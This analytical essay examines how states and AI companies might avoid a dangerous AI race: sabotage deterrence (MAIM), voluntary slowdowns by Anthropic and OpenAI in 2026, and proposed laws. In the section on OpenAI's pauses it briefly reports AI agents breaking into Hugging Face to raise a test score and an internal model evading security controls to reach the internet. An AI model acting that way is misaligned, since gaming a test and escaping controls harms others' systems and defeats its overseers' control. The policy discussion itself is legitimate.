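Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's AI projects are easy to disrupt because their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere.

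MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. In two tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. The author had not yet seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halt development in a game. The sample is small, and the rules of such games reflect what their designers believe, but the outcome is plausible. A delayed state can still gain the advantage it was racing for unless another state overtakes it or the attacker can keep repeating the damage, and the victim will try to fix whatever weakness the first attack exposed.

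The threat may also be too mild. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early commentary on the proposal, argues that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, the state might as well race and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If rivals threaten to sabotage projects that use especially risky methods, a developer may choose safer ones, and one that chooses to defend itself against sabotage has to spend money it could have used for research.

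This reply is reasonable, but its claim is more modest than the original one. Steering a rival away from one research method achieves less than stopping a bid for dominance, and the rival may still get there first by another method.

Even a state that could stop a project might be afraid to. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's project has a 50 per cent chance of leaving it dominated, and that sabotage would cut this to 20 per cent. If war would be twice as bad as domination, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to war is below 15 per cent. If the government thinks the original chance of domination is only 10 per cent, and sabotage would cut it to 4, the limit falls to 3 per cent. A threat to sabotage AI is therefore most believable from a government that takes superintelligence very seriously.

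Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments are ready to threaten sabotage over AI. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States in AI, and states considered training AI legitimate and missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes. In March 2026 Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but as part of a conflict with the United States, not to enforce a limit on AI.

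### Sparing states that hold back

To be deterred, a state has to believe that racing will bring an attack and that restraint will not. Suppose a slow AI programme is worth 4 to a state, a fast one is worth 10, and a successful attack would leave it with nothing. If compliant states are safe, a more than 60 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to deter the state from racing. If compliant states face a 25 per cent chance of a successful attack, that threshold rises to 70 per cent, and if they face a 50 per cent chance, it rises to 80 per cent. Attacks on compliant states therefore make racing more attractive, whether the attacker is mistaken or acting in bad faith.

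A spoiler has a motive to attack in bad faith. Suppose an attack would deprive a rival of capability worth 10 and, if the rival is racing, also spare the attacker an expected harm of 6. The attack is worthwhile if its downsides for the attacker, including the risk of war and retaliation, total less than the amount in the table.

| Attacker's w | Attack on a compliant rival pays if it costs less than | Attack on a racing rival pays if it costs less than |
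|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 16 |

Rivalry makes a state's threat to attack racers more believable, but it makes its promise to spare compliant rivals less believable. If an attack costs 4, a state with no rivalry attacks only racers, while a state with a w of 0.5 attacks whether or not its rival is racing. Raising the cost to 7 makes the second state spare compliant rivals, but it also stops the first from attacking racers, so the first state's threat is no longer believable.

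A state with a high w will therefore stop at deterrence only if it would lose more than it gained by attacking a compliant rival. The threat of retaliation can make the expected loss that large. If the victim destroys an equally valuable part of the attacker's AI programme, the attacker loses 10 and gains only 10w from the original damage. If p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and succeeds in hitting back, then, ignoring other losses, the attacker can expect to gain overall only if w is greater than p. A state with a w of 0.5 would leave its rival alone if the chance of successful retaliation was at least 50 per cent.

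Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters a racer whoever is behind it. That is true for racers, but compliant states need to know who attacked them, because they cannot retaliate against an unknown attacker. Covert sabotage, at the bottom of the escalation ladder, is the least likely to start a war, but it is also the easiest to use against compliant states.

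Nuclear deterrence protects states that do nothing, because each side can retaliate after a first strike and so neither gains by attacking. Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts this logic by basing peace on the first strike. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier made a similar comparison, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They likened it instead to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. This explains how MAIM could stop a racing state without a second strike, but not what would protect other states. Today, a state whose data centres were disabled could probably still retaliate, but this might become harder once its armed forces relied on the AI systems run there.

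Vague red lines make the problem worse, because the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja consider useful for keeping a racer cautious also lets a spoiler claim that almost any project has gone too far. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja responded that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotage against it is self-defence. People can sincerely hold either view, but if each state decides for itself when sabotage is self-defence, a spoiler can use the same justification.

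### Attacks to keep a monopoly

A preventive attack is one a state launches to avoid being weaker later. MAIM is mainly about states that fall behind and attack the leader, but the leader may be more likely to attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged war unlikely. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and kept that conclusion in a later version for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

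A state that attacks a rival to keep its monopoly is acting as a spoiler, even if it acts out of fear. The rival may have broken no rule and may only be catching up. If a doctrine treats sabotage of threatening AI projects as legitimate, the leading state could easily use it to excuse such an attack.

In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the RAND paper on when such attacks become tempting. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from coming first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states have more reason to think they can catch up. Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise governments: persuading leaders that AI is immensely powerful may make them careful, but it may also make them more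 willing to attack.

The same dilemma affects MAIM. As the calculation of war risk showed, the threat is hard to believe unless leaders think superintelligence could decide their country's fate, and leaders who think so are also the most likely to attack preventively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that preventive war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. The leading state's restraint would therefore have to include some limit on how it could use its lead.

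Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race rather than on MAIM. They argue that rational states will escalate anyway unless they cooperate, and that announced thresholds and gradual steps would make the conflict less chaotic. This is convincing if states would otherwise attack each other without any rules. It is much weaker if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, because a doctrine of sabotage might then create more danger than it removed. Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese officials yet expect a sudden strategic defeat. He fears that MAIM would make them watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and he and his RAND colleagues have warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

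### Whether to protect AI projects

Advocates and critics of MAIM give states opposite advice about defence. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals can't deter a project they can't damage. The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

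Protection works well against a spoiler because it makes sabotage harder without requiring anybody to judge the spoiler's motives. But it also protects racers, and it may rule out the milder threats against them first. Suppose covert sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war and an open military strike has a 30 per cent chance. The government in the earlier example would accept a risk of up to 15 per cent, so it would be willing to carry out the sabotage but not the strike. If its rival's defences rule out covert sabotage, it has to give up or threaten a strike it would rather not carry out. A government that feared domination more might go ahead with the strike.

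Hendrycks and Khoja consider heavy protection useful evidence of hostile intent when a state also refuses to negotiate. But companies also need protection against thieves, terrorists and ordinary spies, so good security alone is weak evidence of a state's plans. A partial solution would be to guard a model's weights closely while keeping the largest training runs in data centres that rivals can find and, if necessary, disable. The owner would then have to trust its rivals not to disable the data centres without cause.

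Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while making their societies more resilient and watching each other closely. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. His plan protects compliant states much better than MAIM does, but it would do little if one side started a fast and dangerous recursion. He thinks such a sudden leap is unlikely, and much of his disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues stems from this forecast.

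### Putting the threat behind an agreement

Sabotage might be less dangerous if states used it to enforce an agreement rather than their own individual red lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed something like this in *Time* in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to cooperation, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

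An agreement could increase what a state loses by attacking a compliant rival and reduce what it loses by attacking a violator. Members would agree on the limits in advance and use inspections to show they were keeping to them. A state that attacked a compliant project would find it harder to claim self-defence and could face retaliation or sanctions from several countries. If that raised the loss from an unjustified attack to 8 in the earlier example, while the loss from a justified one was 4, every state would be willing to attack a racer, but only those with a w above 0.8 would attack a compliant rival.

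MIRI recommends setting the limits well before AI can automate its own research, for instance by restricting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and an early limit leaves time to investigate a suspected breach and respond with something milder than an attack. However, states would also forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI.

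The members would still have to decide who may order an attack. If each can act alone, a spoiler can invent a violation as a pretext, but if the United States and China must both consent, either can block an attack on its own project. Other countries could help judge the evidence and have a strong interest in doing so because, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, even a state's allies would be in danger if it lost control of a superintelligence. But they could not easily force a superpower to accept their verdict, and a superpower that expected its rival to make a decisive breakthrough within weeks might not wait for one.

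## Voluntary slowdowns by AI companies and their rivals' responses

A company can also slow down before its rivals agree to, hoping they will follow. This requires no treaty and threatens nobody, but the company may fall behind. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their work, while every large developer, including these two, kept releasing new models.

### What a costly step can prove

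In the two-developer game at the start, even two well-meaning developers (w = 0) may race because each suspects the other of being a spoiler. One could try to remove that suspicion by giving something up first. A promise would not be enough, because a spoiler would make the same promise. A sacrifice is more convincing, but only if it is larger than a spoiler would be willing to make.

Suppose both developers will race unless the step persuades the partner to hold back. If it does, a well-meaning developer also holds back and its payoff rises from 2 to 4, so it will pay up to 2 for the step. A spoiler would take the step and then race against its trusting partner, raising its payoff from 2 − 2w to 3, a gain of 1 + 2w. At a w of 0.3, the spoiler will pay at most 1.6, so only the well-meaning developer would take a step that costs 1.8. Once w passes 0.5, the spoiler will pay more than the well-meaning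 developer, so wasting money can't prove good faith, however large the amount.

A step that helps the rival is stronger evidence that a developer means well, because a spoiler counts the rival's gain as a further loss. If the rival gains as much as the developer loses, the developer has to give up more than (1 + 2w)/(1 + w) to prove its intentions. That threshold is never above 1.5, so a well-meaning developer can always exceed it.

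| Spoiler's w | Cost needed if the rival gains nothing | Cost needed if the rival gains as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

On this reasoning, a company that delays its next model shows more good faith than one that spends the same amount on a safety institute, but it also takes a bigger risk. If the company gives up 1.5 and its partner races anyway, it has strengthened a competitor at its own expense. Even if it can see whether the partner reciprocates before giving up anything more, it needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that the partner will. Giving up 0.2 is worth trying if the company is at least 10 per cent sure, but every spoiler in this game would give up 0.2 as well.

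All of this assumes that the slowdown is real. A spoiler that announces a pause and keeps training in secret gains its partner's trust while giving up almost nothing. It can also applaud other companies' slowdowns, which requires no sacrifice and leaves it further ahead if they go through with them. Well-meaning companies applaud restraint too, so applause is weak evidence of whether a company is well-meaning or a spoiler.

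### Promises and pauses up to September

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Whether it pauses now depends partly on what its rivals do, and on a judgement about the size of its lead that outsiders can't easily check. The company would not have to pause for as long as it considered its lead insignificant.

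Anthropic did hold a model back in the same months. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, the company withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That estimate is his own, but the episode shows that a company can weaken its promise and still hold back a model. The blog post also describes an early pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. That condition protects the company from slowing down alone, but it also means the company need not slow down at all until the last rival agrees.

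In July, employees of the leading companies described the problem similarly in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field, but the signatories did not promise to slow anything themselves.

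The statement could still have had some effect, because in a stag hunt each party needs evidence about what the others want. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that the others know. Amodei also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. But support was uneven, with Anthropic and OpenAI accounting for 863 of the 1,134 names, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, in a copy of the list from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

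OpenAI's first pause that summer followed an accident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

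In a second pause the same month, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

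None of this was conditional on what other companies did. Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released, but not whether OpenAI's chips were idle. Companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI had a cheaper model out by 26 October and released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

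These pauses are weaker evidence of OpenAI's attitude to its rivals than their cost might suggest. Any company, even a spoiler, would have legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix models that break into other people's computers.

### What rivals endorsed in September

By early September, several leading figures in AI were asking to be slowed down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wrote this three days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

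In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Pachocki also gave the best argument he knew for training smarter models quickly, which is that defenders will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. But a spoiler could use the same argument to justify any amount of racing.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who believed they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Amodei called for shared restraint too in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he included one step that Anthropic would take by itself, letting embedded evaluators into the company. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States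 to seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

Rivals supported some parts more than others. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed federal safety standards and said the company did not need to wait for a law before acting. He agreed that progress should be slower than it could be but did not say how much slower, and he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI competes with both companies, also said development needed to slow.

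Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a handful of powerful companies in one country setting the limits on how fast the technology could advance. A smaller competitor has an obvious interest in this argument, but a pact among leading companies could be used to keep others behind. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that outside auditing would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settled and published their commitments.

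So the step that was matched most quickly is the one that slows a company least. It may still be a good test of intentions. An evaluator with real access is only a nuisance to a company that keeps its word, but could expose a secret training run at one that doesn't. Accepting the evaluator can therefore signal honesty, because a cheat has much more to lose than an honest developer. This works only if the evaluator has as much access as an employee and is free to report what it finds.

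Anthropic has shown some willingness to accept outside scrutiny that could embarrass it. It invited METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

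The White House then promoted a similar idea, and on 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It was the broadest step of the year because it brought in Google and Meta. However, a company can have strong internal controls and outside auditors and still develop AI as fast as it can, so a company's signature gave its rivals little reason to expect it to slow down.

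### Pachocki's shared limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He wanted to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI calculates log-perplexity by taking text that was not in the training data and averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.76 means that the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of e^(−0.76), or 47 per cent.

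| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | about 50% | Further abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

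Small improvements in models' prediction scores have gone with large changes in what the models can do, according to accounts of Pachocki's post in The Vanguard USA and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at what point. He thought AI could help produce rapid advances in training as early as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up. For these reasons, he argued for a limit that takes effect before anyone has demonstrated a specific danger.

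OpenAI gave up some secrecy to make the proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures let competitors see more clearly where the company stands, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them "at a real cost". But a published score reveals how capable a company is, not whether it has held back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how capable rivals are can make a close race more dangerous.

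The limits were conditional on others agreeing, and they lacked numbers. Pachocki gave one example of the progress that should be required before crossing them, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal did not say how to measure such a milestone or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he set no first limit and no date. How much OpenAI offered depends on where the limit is set. A limit just below its current score would stop the company soon, whereas a distant one would not constrain it for now and might let followers catch up.

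Companies could cheat even if they agreed on a perplexity limit. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, so other companies would have to test on different material or submit their models to a common examiner. Microsoft's AI chief objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki himself acknowledged that a model that reasons at length becomes more capable without any fall in its perplexity. This weakness would be the most useful to a spoiler, which could stop exactly at the limit and keep strengthening its model by other means.

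The Vanguard USA found no sign in Pachocki's post or TechCrunch's coverage that any other developer had agreed to the proposal, but this was within days of publication, too soon to call it a refusal. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea as company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said these could loosen as safeguards improve. They also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept comparable standards, the same uncertainty that makes cooperation fail in a stag hunt.

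### Anthropic's six weeks

The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

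Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* adds that the company had moved dozens of employees to safety work and would move more than 100 others. None of these steps depended on what rivals did.

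Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months. If METR's estimate of the company's speed is right, the company can make as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in about twelve at the previous year's pace. But work on its other models continued, so delaying one training run did not necessarily put the whole company six weeks behind.

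The other new rule makes Anthropic wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement. How far the wait sets Anthropic back depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research is a fifth faster with the new model than with the old one, the setback is a little over two days. If it is twice as fast, the setback is a week. The rule therefore slows Anthropic only slightly today, but would slow it more as AI took over more of the research.

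Outsiders cannot easily check either commitment. No outsider saw the original November date, according to techtrenches.dev, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would surely expose a sham.

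Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is better evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, the company told investors in the filing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, which is why even techtrenches.dev accepts that something changed. The filing is weaker evidence that Anthropic slowed down for the good of the industry, because the owner of a valuable model has good reason to secure it before training a better one.

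### Google's autumn releases

Google's new models could look like a rival's opportunistic response. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October and announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two days after Anthropic's filing. Carbon became generally available to developers on 10 November, and two more models followed by 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

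The dates don't support that interpretation. Dias (2026) recalls in *Nothing is on Fire at Google* that Google's chief executive was already discussing Gemini 4 and the company's most ambitious pretraining run yet in July. In September the head of Google DeepMind said the model was close to release (The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*). The releases were therefore coming whether or not Anthropic slowed down. Google did not stop, but the releases don't show that anyone else's restraint made it speed up.

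A gap in Google's releases cannot be counted as restraint either. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but did not release it that summer. Dias cites a Bloomberg report that the model's coding had fallen short of Google's goals.

Carbon took first place on an independent index of model capability, with 59 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra (Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026)). A one-point lead doesn't show how many customers changed supplier. Any switching would also be hard to attribute to restraint, because prices were changing at the same time. OpenAI released a mid-tier model at half its predecessor's price two days before Carbon appeared (PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model by a fifth in November, and Google sold Carbon at half price until the end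 of that month.

Anthropic's delay could hardly have lost it customers by then. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and a model whose pretraining starts in January will not reach customers until later in 2027, which is when any weakening of Anthropic's products from the delay would show.

Google released Carbon more cautiously than a company concerned only with speed would have. It offered the model to people defending computer systems almost two weeks before other developers could use it, which Tom's Hardware compares to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Google may have copied Anthropic, followed the government's wishes after pre-release testing, or reached the same view of the danger independently.

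### Did restraint spread?

Amodei believes that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a developer sets an example and market forces push the others to match it.

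The mechanism is plausible and would work even on a spoiler, which also needs good researchers. But Amodei is both the main source for the claim and a beneficiary of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some job candidates name a practice to fit in, which misleads other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to gain influence over safety, and so induces others to race on both. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that a company's example works best when that company is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

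Openness to evaluators demonstrably spread in 2026, at least as a promise, and so did public support for slowing down. It is much less clear that any company slowed its development because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training that autumn, but OpenAI was responding to its own models' behaviour and Anthropic cited its own security and alignment. KTVU lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that the companies disclosed between July and September. Developers facing the same danger in the same months may all slow down without influencing each other.

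A company that slows down for its own reasons can still make everyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down if the risk is high enough, even when its rival never will. Such a slowdown is more likely to last than one the company will regret if nobody reciprocates. But it does little to persuade rivals, who learn that the company was worried about its own systems but may not be worried about their own. A rival that thinks its models are safe can use the extra weeks to keep developing them.

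There is just as little proof that restraint harmed the companies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy it. The rise therefore doesn't show how investors judged the delay. Both companies say restraint put them at a competitive disadvantage, but they made the estimates themselves and have an interest in appearing to have sacrificed something.

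Anthropic will face a harder test if its security still falls short in January. Extending the delay then, with a rival clearly ahead and investors watching, would mean giving up more than it did in the first six weeks. A spoiler would also have to give up a lot to imitate that extension, as long as evaluators inside the company can confirm that training has not begun.

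## Compulsory limits, competition law and rules written to hold back rivals

Anthropic delayed its next training run without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. A law could make every developer in a country hold back, including those that would never sign an agreement, so a careful company would not lose customers to reckless domestic rivals. But companies help write laws, and one that gains when others are less capable can ask for a law that hurts its rivals more than itself.

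### What a penalty changes

Suppose the government fines a developer for racing in the two-developer game and keeps the money. A developer with rivalry weight w gains 4w − 1 by racing when the other holds back, and 2 + w by racing when the other races. A fine larger than both amounts makes restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does. The fine has to exceed 2 at w = 0 and 3 at w = 1. A fine can therefore deter even the most rivalrous developer, whereas the threat to end cooperation cannot. If the government catches only half of all violations, the fine has to be twice as large.

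A smaller fine also helps, because a developer then needs less trust in its partner to hold back itself. With a fine of 1, a developer with no rivalry needs to be only 33 per cent sure that its partner will hold back, instead of 67 per cent.

Quartz (2026) reports that a framework Anthropic published in June would tie penalties to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations. A company that expects to win the race might still decide that any fine is worth paying, so most proposals for strong regulation also let the government block a model.

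In September, Amodei argued for compulsion in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. He called regulation the most effective way to slow the field because it covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. In November he added that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

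American law would not stop Chinese developers from racing. Amodei proposes blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. He thinks this would keep American companies far enough ahead to take more care. Like the existing controls, it would give China no reason to slow down.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the most advanced models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The law would also tie the pace of development to progress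 on safety, so the government could stop a company from training or using a model that had passed certain capability limits without matching safeguards.

According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Each AI model can speed up the research that produces the next. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it can contribute to that research, this cycle can repeat at most four times a year, however fast the models work. With a 60-day wait, the limit is six.

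By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait delays a developer by 15 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, 45 days if twice as fast, and 81 days if ten times as fast.

But the rule limits only how often the loop can run, and each run could still bring a large advance. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. A developer might also divide a large advance into several models, each too similar to the last to trigger the wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. Under Amodei's proposal, a competent agency could also extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

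Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed. He also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both and adds that liability alone is not enough. A company probably could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the danger would suggest.

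### Demands for a ban and for no limits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules.

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

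Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulators cannot judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose later. If they are right, a government could make a dangerous model look safe by approving it. This is a serious problem for Amodei's principle of tying capabilities to safeguards, which requires the government to measure both. A ban on superintelligence also requires a way to tell where superintelligence begins, but a general pause does not.

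Opponents of new limits doubt either the danger or the regulators. In September President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He has also argued that strict rules would help China catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

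According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks developers have a strong market incentive to correct their models' behaviour because people will not buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about dangers to the customer, but it is weaker for a model that serves its customer well and breaks into somebody else's computers, or for one that nobody outside the company has used.

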